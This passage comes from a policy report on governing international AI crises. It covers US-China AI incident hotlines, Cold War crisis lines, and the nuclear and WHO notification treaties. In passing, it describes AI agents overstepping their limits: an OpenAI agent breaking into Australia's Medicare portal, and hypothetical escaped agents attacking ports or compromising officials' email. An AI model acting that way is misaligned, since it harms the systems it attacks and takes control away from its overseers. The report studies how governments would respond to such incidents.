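The G20 is the smallest of the three that includes both the United States and China. It has no charter, so a seat is less secure than it seems. President Trump boycotted South Africa's summit in 2025 and then excluded South Africa, a founding member, from the 2026 summit, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026). The American invitation list for the 2026 summit, in Miami on 14 and 15 December, adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From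 G20 Invites* (2026). Germany's chancellor asked Washington to invite South Africa, whose ambassador said his government had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the next host.

The United Nations could not have dropped a member this way, because expulsion requires a Security Council recommendation and a General Assembly vote. The host's control of the guest list is convenient for a group that has to act within hours, but it gives a government that may need the group's help a reason not to rely on it.

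Small states might accept less than a seat in the group handling a crisis. They mostly need early warning that a model they use is unsafe, the fix when others get it, and someone to call. A small group could offer all of this without slowing down, and most states would probably accept its decisions more readily if it did.

### Companies in the room

At Évian the companies helped to design their own oversight, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Some of what they proposed would plainly benefit them. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than many, and a coalition without China would shut out Chinese competitors. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the standards proposal "obviously self-serving" but recommends accepting it if governments and civil society take part and the standards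 are enforceable. It warns that purely technical standards would offer only an appearance of accountability.

In the 1990s, large banks pressed the Basel Committee to let them measure risk with their own models, arguing that they understood their business better than any regulator. The Committee agreed for trading losses in 1996 and for loans in 2004. In 2017 it set a floor to limit how much the models could reduce the capital banks had to hold. The political scientist Kevin Young found in 2012 that although the banks had regular access to the Committee, they often failed to get what they wanted.

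The reply to the objection against including companies is that only they know what happened. Without OpenAI's logs, Australia could not have known that an AI agent had broken into the Medicare portal. Chesterman takes the danger of capture seriously, but also points out that a few firms have the power to decide what to build and when to release it. Participants in a crisis meeting without the companies would have to guess at the facts and then ask the companies to carry out the decision.

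A company could supply facts without having a vote by joining the first part of a call, explaining what its logs show, answering questions and leaving before governments decide. Its description of the problem would still influence their decision. In June the US government acted on one company's claim about another company's model, and Anthropic replied that the claim was exaggerated. Both companies had an interest in the outcome.

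Governments therefore need a second source of facts, and the best one available is the AI safety institutes that test models themselves. The British institute had worked on Fable before its launch, so it was well placed to judge the alleged flaw. Few countries have such an institute, so most would have to rely on another country's. The companies at Évian also all came from the G7 countries or their partners. If a crisis began with a Chinese company's model, nobody in that group would have seen the logs.

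## Crisis lines between rival governments

If a Chinese company's model caused an AI crisis, US officials would have to get the facts from the Chinese government. Rival governments sometimes set up a crisis line, or hotline, to communicate in emergencies. It carries a message between capitals within minutes and proves who sent it, but it doesn't oblige either government to answer or tell the truth.

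### The Washington–Moscow line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bargained mainly by letter. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, the first to suggest a settlement, took roughly 12 hours to reach Washington in full because the American embassy in Moscow had to translate, encode and cable it in sections. The next morning, while Kennedy's advisers were still discussing the first letter, Radio Moscow broadcast a second with tougher terms. Khrushchev accepted the final deal over the same station because that was the quickest way to reach Kennedy.

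Eight months later, on 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone of legend, because written messages left time for translation and removed the risk of misjudging a tone of voice. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Operators encoded each message with keys the two sides had exchanged through their embassies, so a message that decoded properly could only have come from the other government.

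Each government promised to keep its end of the line working and to deliver messages promptly to its own leader, but neither promised to reply. The operators sent each other test messages every hour, many of them passages from literature.

The first serious use came in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. Washington and Moscow exchanged about 20 messages in six days. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier that the planes leaving American carriers were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders could already see the planes but needed an explanation for them.

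The closest precedent for an AI crisis line is the US-Russian channel for cyber incidents. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange notices about missiles around the clock. In 2013 the American and Russian governments agreed to use the centers for warnings about cyber incidents too. They also added a voice line between the White House and the Kremlin, and direct contact between the two countries' technical response teams. On 31 October 2016, American officials used this system to warn Russia against interfering in that year's presidential election. Russia received the message but gave a noncommittal reply, and WikiLeaks went on publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen.

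### Lines between the American and Chinese militaries

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and the two defence ministries since 2008, but the two governments have often failed to talk when it mattered.

| Event | What happened to communication |
|---|---|
| May 1999: American planes bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | China's president takes no call from President Clinton for about a week |
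| April 2001: an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The American ambassador waits about 12 hours to see a senior Chinese diplomat |
| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | China cancels three sets of military talks, including one on safety at sea |
| February 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declines a call, and the two defence chiefs have no substantive talk until April 2024 |

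The 2001 collision killed the Chinese pilot and damaged the American plane, which landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Officials in Beijing may have spent the first hours trying to find out from their own navy what had happened, and a better line to Washington would not have helped with that. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the military line, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

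But some calls got through. On 30 October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Before the first call, American intelligence had suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack.

One explanation for the difference is that Li lost nothing by listening. After the Belgrade bombing, a Chinese leader who took the call might have seemed to be accepting an American excuse. After the balloon incident, the Chinese defence ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Refusing to talk was a way for China to punish the United States with fairly little harm to itself. An AI incident that embarrassed or angered one side could easily lead to the same reaction.

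Chinese officials and scholars also object to the military lines themselves, which they usually compare to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. American ships and planes patrol near China's coast, while Chinese ones seldom go near America's. A line makes those patrols safer for the United States by keeping accidents from escalating, but China wants the patrols to stop.

The United States replies that the patrols are lawful because they take place in international waters and airspace, and that they will continue with or without a crisis line. Without one, both sides face more danger, and the pilot who died in the 2001 collision was Chinese. Suppose, for illustration, that one patrol in 1,000 leads to a crisis and that a working line would halve this rate. China would then face fewer crises unless the line led the United States to at least double its patrols, which seems unlikely. This argument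 is weak if Chinese leaders care more about the number of patrols than the number of crises.

The seat-belt objection is weaker for AI because the risks run in both directions, much more than they do with patrols. American officials already complain about Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and they would want warnings too. A Chinese official could still see the line as a licence for careless testing, since an American company whose agent broke into Chinese computers might face milder consequences if officials could explain it away with a quick call.

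### The AI channel of 2026

The two governments had tried talking about AI before. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written before the September agreement, describes a first official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed. In May 2026 China announced a new AI dialogue as an outcome of Trump's visit to Beijing, but the American government issued no matching statement.

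The incident channel came out of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press). Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

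Trump and Xi agreed to the channel during Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The two governments published separate statements, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
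| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The line | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The two governments probably negotiated the wording, since their texts are almost identical apart from the Trump administration's own term for AI. That is an improvement on May, when only China announced anything. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But on 3 October, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still treated the notification system as an American proposal. The leaders may have agreed to little more than having a channel.

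Bessent gave the fullest description in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. He wanted it to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

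Bessent's wording makes each government responsible for its own country's models. This works if an American agent breaks into a Chinese ministry, but other cases are less clear. Chinese companies publish the weights of many models, so criminals in a third country could use one to attack American hospitals without anyone in China knowing. If Chinese hackers stole an American model, the United States would have the duty to warn, even though it was the victim of the theft.

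Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the main AI result Bessent reported was an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. The article does not mention the incident channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work. In December the head of MI6 was still calling for AI crisis hotlines with China.

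| Question | What officials have announced | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | A "serious" incident | What counts as serious, and how soon the alert is due |
| Who staffs the line? | Nothing | Which office answers, and at what hours |
| Must the other side reply? | Nothing | Whether anyone has to acknowledge an alert or act on it |
| Do companies take part? | Nothing | Whether they must supply facts, and who passes warnings on to them |

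EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out two of these gaps, staffing and what follows an alert, two days before the Shenzhen meeting. The governments could have settled some of this privately, since governments don't usually publish their emergency phone numbers. But a company that discovers a dangerous incident needs to know whom to call, and so far nobody has publicly told companies.

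The AI channel is also vulnerable because it grew out of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, and that it would handle the follow-up there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). If the truce collapses, the AI talks may stop too, as the military talks did after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. China's Foreign Ministry does seem to want the AI dialogue to continue. Asked whether it was a sufficient framework for governing AI, a ministry spokesperson said that China was willing to keep it going but saw the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental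 dialogue* (2026).

### Who would answer the phone

A crisis line needs an office at each end, and neither government has an obvious choice. Asia Society attributes this to a split between officials with technical skill and officials with power.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, through voluntary agreements with companies | Several institutes linked in a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association |
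| Cyber security and intelligence | The National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director and the cyber defence agency CISA | The ministries of state security and public security |
| Regulating companies | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The Cyberspace Administration, which clears AI services before release |
| Diplomacy | The State Department | The Foreign Ministry |
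| Leading these talks | The Treasury | Vice-Premier He Lifeng |

The Treasury leads on the American side because Bessent runs the trade talks that produced the dialogue. It has few staff for this and little experience with AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience with frontier models, but it can't order a company to do anything, and in April the White House pushed out its new head after four days. The NSA has expertise and influence, but it also attacks foreign networks, so a Chinese official would hesitate to send it details of a weakness in Chinese systems.

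China has a similar problem. The Foreign Ministry speaks for the country but can't direct the security ministries, the Cyberspace Administration or the army. The American centre has no direct counterpart, because China's association of testing institutes is a network that doesn't test models itself.

If the Treasury gets a Chinese alert on a Friday night about a model attacking port software, someone there has to reach CISA, which knows the ports, the NSA, which can look for the attacker, and perhaps the American company that runs the computers. If the alert has to pass through four offices in turn, and each takes three hours, twelve hours will pass before anyone acts. Australia lost nine days this way after OpenAI reported the Medicare breach. The White House could give the job to its new AI task force, but a task force with a 120-day assignment is poorly suited to running a phone line that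 someone must still answer in three years.

Asia Society says the Geneva talks failed mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran them without people who could evaluate models. This is plausible, though a new administration might also have dropped talks led by experts. A crisis line run by career officials would at least be easier to keep through an election.

### What would make the line usable

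The easiest improvement to a crisis line is for each side to name a duty officer who is available at all hours and can acknowledge a message without asking anyone first. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so an alert sent from Washington at 3 pm on a Friday arrives at 4 am on Saturday. The acknowledgement should confirm only that the message has arrived and give a time for the next contact. Chinese officials have avoided calls partly because answering looked like accepting the American account of events, and a standard acknowledgement would make it easier to answer without conceding anything.

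Drills would show whether an AI crisis line works. The Moscow line's operators practised every hour, which kept the equipment and staff ready. An AI line might need a daily test message and, a few times a year, an exercise in which one side reports an imaginary runaway agent and the other has to find the right engineer. Regular tests also give early warning of trouble between the governments, because a side that stops answering them probably no longer plans to use the line in a crisis.

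The duty officer also needs technical contacts who can explain what the message means. A useful first alert about an escaped agent would include the addresses it is attacking from, the software flaws it uses, the accounts it has taken over, whether any human ordered the attack, and what the developer is doing to stop it. Most of this is in the developer's logs. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identifies the absence of companies as a key gap in the American proposal. Companies don't need their own access to the line, but each frontier developer should have an engineer whom the duty officer can reach at any hour. Chinese companies would have to provide one too.

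Agreed terms are especially important because the two governments work in different languages and already use different names for the subject. Most researchers use "super intelligence" only for systems far more capable than any human. If a coding agent misbehaved and an urgent alert called it a "super intelligence incident," a Chinese translator might think something much worse had happened. China's national framework, updated in September 2025, grades AI risks and covers loss of control, and Asia Society suggests it as a starting point for technical talks. The line itself might need only a one-page glossary and a standard form.

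Proving who sent a message is also harder than in 1963, now that anyone can fake a voice or a video call. In an AI crisis, the agent may have got into the email or telephone systems officials normally use. The line therefore needs its own equipment and encryption keys, kept apart from ordinary networks.

These steps require less trust than they might seem to. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism only requires the two sides to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. He thinks that contact points, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that the mechanism was easily achievable but doubted that the two governments would use it effectively, and the military record supports his doubt.

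A crisis line doesn't need a new treaty. The 1963 memorandum that set up the line between the United States and the Soviet Union took effect when the two governments signed it, without a vote in the US Senate, and the line has outlasted the Soviet Union. A formal agreement also doesn't guarantee that a channel stays open. China and the United States signed an agreement on maritime safety consultations in 1998, but China cancelled the meetings in 2022. By contrast, when Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, probably because it didn't want anyone to mistake a test launch for an attack.

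A binding duty to acknowledge alerts, say within an hour, might still be worth having. The other government would know without inspectors if its alert went unanswered, whereas it might never discover a hidden incident. A government that broke the duty would only damage its reputation for keeping promises, and it could comply with an empty reply, but even that would show that somebody had read the message.

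The US Congress and the Chinese State Council could each require companies in their own country to supply facts to the duty officer, and neither would need the other country's consent. Asia Society expects the wider dialogue to take at least a year or two and to produce several limited measures, not a single arms-control treaty. The two governments could name the two offices much sooner, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

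## How treaty bodies have handled emergencies

Governments wrote one of the main emergency treaties in the five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, requires governments to warn one another and was in force by the end of October.

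| Date in 1986 | Event | Days since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Sweden detects the fallout, and the Soviet Union admits the accident | 2 |
| 21 May | The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) orders a draft treaty | 25 |
| 21 July | Experts from 62 states start work in Vienna | 86 |
| 15 August | The experts agree on a text | 111 |
| 26 September | Governments adopt the convention | 153 |
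| 27 October | The convention enters into force | 184 |

### Why it took five months

The IAEA already existed, and Chatham House credits it with giving governments a place to negotiate. The treaty also built on soft law. As Watanabe explains in *Multilateral conventions*, an article in the agency's journal, the IAEA had published non-binding guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on emergency assistance and on which accidents to report.

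The duty was also narrow. Governments promised to warn and to share information, but not to make reactors safer or to pay for damage abroad. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the two treaties on liability for nuclear accidents, so foreign victims of Chernobyl could not use them. Governments agreed on warnings within five months of the disaster. Revising the liability rules took much longer, with negotiations running from 1988 to 2004, according to a legal history published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019).

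The convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. Denmark, Norway and Czechoslovakia gave theirs on the first day by signing without a separate ratification.

Negotiators also left the hardest subject, nuclear weapons, out of the duty to notify. Iran's expert wanted the duty to cover weapons and weapons tests. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of them, even an implicit one, according to the negotiating record in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The compromise was a one-sentence article under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the duty doesn't cover. The American, Soviet, Chinese and British experts indicated that their governments would report weapons accidents with effects across borders.

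### Which accidents count

Under the United Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), an accident triggers the duty if it meets two conditions:

- Radioactive material has escaped, or is likely to, from a listed facility or activity. The list includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores, transport, medical and industrial isotopes, and power sources in spacecraft.
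- The material has crossed a border, or may cross one, in a way "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The government must then notify the affected states "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, but the convention sets no limit in hours. Every member must also name a contact point that is available at all times. Australia had no such contact point for AI incidents when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach.

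Italy's expert objected that the state where the accident happened would judge whether it met both conditions. Italy first proposed a duty to report any significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. With Austria and Switzerland, it then proposed a compromise that would also have covered any release serious enough for a government to take emergency measures to protect its own people. Other governments could have seen such measures for themselves. Some experts said the proposal went beyond their mandate, and the narrower text was adopted.

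### Fukushima, the ruthenium cloud and Nyonoksa

The earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station struck Japan at 05:46 universal time on 11 March 2011. According to the agency's report to its board (IAEA, 2011), its own earthquake specialists raised the alarm, and its emergency system was active 56 minutes after the earthquake. Staff made contact with Japan's nuclear regulator 39 minutes later, and sent the first message to member states 2 hours and 20 minutes after the earthquake. They then worked around the clock in shifts of up to 20 people, and by mid-May more than 200 employees from across the agency had volunteered for shifts.

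The agency could pass on information quickly but depended on Japan for most of it. In the first week, its director general flew to Tokyo to ask for more openness, and the agency sent liaison officers to improve communication with the regulator. Japan first rated the accident at level 4 on the seven-level international scale and did not raise the rating to 7, the same as Chernobyl's, until 12 April.

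Japan also supplied its information under the optional article, so the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl apparently never formally triggered the duty that governments had created after it. This did little harm, because Japan wanted to cooperate and the IAEA's emergency staff act whether or not a state invokes the convention.

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that comes from nuclear fuel, and no government reported an accident. The IAEA asked its members for measurements and sent them the results on 13 October. NEI Magazine reported that the public saw the results only after a leak. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, a study of about 1,100 air samples and 200 fallout samples, traced the cloud to a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Russia's Mayak complex. Russia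 denied any accident there.

The list does not cover military accidents involving weapons. But *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) compared the ruthenium on air filters from before, during and after the release, and found it consistent with civilian nuclear activity. Reprocessing plants are on the list, so the first condition was probably met. The second probably wasn't, because the IAEA considered the levels outside Russia far too low to require protective measures. The government responsible may therefore have had no duty to warn anyone, though Italy's first proposal would probably have covered the release.

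The third case was an explosion on 8 August 2019 at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, which killed five employees of the state nuclear company. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that when the IAEA asked about the explosion, Russia answered that the convention didn't apply because the site was not a facility for "the peaceful use of nuclear energy". Russia added that radiation in the region was normal.

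That first argument is weak. In a legal analysis republished by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, Berthold Moser writes that it makes no difference whether a listed facility is civilian or military. *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019) reports that in October 2019 an American official attributed the explosion to a nuclear reaction that occurred while a Russian crew was recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the seabed. If he was right, the missile's power source may well have counted as a reactor "wherever located". Russia's claim that radiation was normal was a better defence, because there was no duty to notify without a significant effect abroad.

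The global network for detecting nuclear tests includes 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, seven of them in Russia. Five days after the explosion, only two of the seven were still sending data. Russian officials blamed network problems, and a deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary".

The convention worked well in the case where the government had little reason to hide an accident everyone could see. In the two harder cases, the notification system produced no warning, and the convention's wording gave the government a way to deny that it owed one. A treaty on AI incidents that depended on "significant effects abroad" would have the same weakness. In the Medicare case, for example, the US government could have pointed out that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records.

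### How the International Health Regulations work

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a much more detailed procedure. The current International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, set out six steps:

1. **Assessment.** National health officials assess an urgent report within 48 hours by asking four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, they must report it.
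2. **Notice.** The government tells WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
3. **Checking.** WHO can also follow up reports from doctors, journalists or other governments. It asks the country concerned to confirm them, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply.
4. **Committee.** WHO's director-general calls a committee of independent experts.
5. **Declaration.** The director-general hears the committee's advice and decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern".
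6. **Recommendations.** WHO advises governments on what to do. The advice isn't binding, but a government that restricts traffic more than WHO recommends must explain why.

The four questions would be a useful model for AI. Officials can answer them within a day or two, and two of them are about risks, so a government doesn't have to wait until people abroad are ill. By contrast, the triggers in California's SB 53 mostly require confirmed harm.

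But the binding duties mostly concern reporting. After WHO declares an emergency, governments do not have to follow its advice, just as central banks did not have to join the rate cut of October 2008.

### COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan, China, posted a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO staff found the notice online before China had sent a formal notification.

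| Date | Event | Days since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information | 1 |
| 3 January | China reports 44 cases | 3 |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all member states | 5 |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | 13 |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people | 20 |
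| 23 January | WHO's emergency committee remains divided after two days of meetings | 23 |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency | 30 |

China took two days to answer a request that the regulations required it to answer within one, but the bigger problem was what it left out. On 14 January WHO repeated a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence of spread between people. Recordings later obtained by the Associated Press show that WHO officials complained privately that month about how little China was telling them, while praising its openness in public. They may have feared losing what access they had. WHO could not enter China without permission, so it had no independent way to check China's reports.

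On 22 and 23 January, the committee's members were almost evenly split on whether to declare an emergency. Some thought it was too early because there were few cases outside China, and they disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing. By 30 January there were still fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China, across 18 countries, but the virus had spread between people in several of them.

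The committee advised against restricting travel or trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, and dozens of other countries also adopted restrictions. These had some justification, because countries such as New Zealand later used strict border controls to keep infections low for a long time. WHO's advice may have been wrong, in which case a treaty that made it binding would have made things worse.

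Governments ignored the rest of the advice more often, and with less excuse. Many did little to prepare during February and acted only after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, although the regulations gave that word no legal meaning at the time. The committee's hesitation delayed the emergency declaration by a week, but governments took up to six weeks to respond to it.

Two reviews in 2021 drew different lessons. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, and called that February a lost month. It wanted WHO to be able to publish information and send investigators without a government's approval. A committee that reviewed the regulations found them mostly sound and put more of the blame on governments that had never fully carried them out. Chatham House cites a third review,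 by a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*, which criticised poor transparency and weak cooperation between governments.

The first two findings are fairly consistent. Better rules could have reduced the delay in January by giving WHO facts that China was slow to share. But avoiding the delay in February would have required governments to be better prepared, and they failed to prepare despite a warning.

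Travel bans also discourage reporting. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant, and their government reported it promptly. Within days, Britain, the European Union, the United States and others had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa complained that the restrictions punished it for being good at detecting variants. In the disclosure game described earlier, if the other side disclosed, a government got 4 by disclosing and 3 by withholding. If a travel ban lowers the payoff for disclosing by 1.5, to 2.5, withholding becomes the better choice.

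Similarly, if an AI company's home government reported that one of the company's models had escaped, other countries might ban all of that company's products. An agreement not to impose such bans for a few days after a voluntary report might encourage warnings, but a government whose hospitals were under attack would be unlikely to honour it.

### Ebola and other late declarations

Missing information played a smaller part in WHO's slowest responses. On 23 March 2014 WHO announced that Guinea had reported an outbreak of Ebola, a viral disease that killed about 40 per cent of known patients in that epidemic. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June that the outbreak was out of control. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had already died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

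An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" before the declaration. Internal emails, also obtained by the Associated Press, showed that officials had worried that declaring an emergency could anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO depends on its member states for money and access, so it has reasons not to embarrass them.

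The gap between the first report and the declaration has varied enormously under the same regulations.

| Outbreak | First report to WHO, or found by it | Declaration | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
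| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |

Some of the difference is reasonable, since a local outbreak may not threaten other countries at first. But the range suggests that speed depended more on the judgement of a few people than on the legal text. Swine flu turned out to be milder than feared, and critics accused WHO of overreacting, which may have made its officials more cautious about Ebola. For mpox, the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made a declaration even though a majority of the committee opposed it. A treaty body acts faster when one official has the power to decide and is willing to use it.

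### Treaties between rivals

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996 but is still not in force. It needs ratification by all 44 named states that had nuclear reactors during the negotiations. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, leaving nine of the 44 ratifications missing. The Early Notification Convention could take effect once any three states joined, so no single government could block it.

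The test-ban treaty has nevertheless produced a working organisation. Its staff in Vienna run a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests and supplied radiation data after Fukushima. Members fund the network and mostly send their data even though the treaty is not in force, so in practice the arrangement is informal, despite its unusually large staff. It worked for years, but Russian stations stopped transmitting when their data might have embarrassed Russia. A treaty in force would have required Russia to send the data, though it could not have kept the stations running.

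The IAEA has had more success working between enemies in wartime. In September 2022 its director general led a team across the front line to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied. Some of the team's experts stayed, and the agency still had people there three years later. They could report on the plant's safety to both sides and to everyone else, though they could not stop the fighting around it. Russia and Ukraine had both belonged to the agency for decades, so nobody had to create an organisation that both would admit.

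A government can leave a treaty body, but usually not at once. In July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump gave notice that the United States would leave WHO. The notice period was a year, and President Biden cancelled the departure on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left a year later without paying roughly $260 million that WHO says it owes. WHO had already begun cutting staff, and the departure left it without its largest funder.

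The notice period therefore prevented one withdrawal and only delayed the other. The Early Notification Convention also requires a year's notice, so a government that had already decided to leave would still be bound through most emergencies. A member of an informal body can simply stop attending, but governments announce withdrawals from informal bodies as well as from treaties. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave 66 more organisations, including the UN climate convention and informal groups such as the Global Counterterrorism Forum.

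After COVID-19 broke out, governments also agreed, in December 2021, to negotiate a new treaty. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it doesn't bind any country yet because governments can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify it.

The annex is meant to set the terms on which countries that find a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, in return for access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries want firm guarantees, because during COVID-19 rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. Countries with large drug companies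 worry about discouraging research.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 target for the annex. In September they still had not agreed on which pathogens it should cover or which laboratories and databases would take part, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an article from the advocacy group Third World Network. Some delegates saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. But one of the agreement's architects warned that delay could endanger the process, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Members now hope to finish in time for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

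Even if the negotiations succeed, they will have lasted almost five and a half years before any government can sign. As with Chernobyl, the talks followed a recent disaster and an agency already existed. The main difference is that this treaty's annex divides scarce vaccines between rich and poor countries and requires companies to give up part of what they make, while a government gives up little when it signs a promise to warn others. Chatham House adds that important parts of the agreement, including those on fair access and financing, are missing or non-binding even in the adopted text.

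The Pandemic Agreement is a warning against trying to cover everything at once in an AI treaty. After a disaster, countries might quickly agree on a duty to report incidents, but rules on which countries get the strongest models, or the best defences against them, would probably take years to negotiate.

### What informal bodies lack

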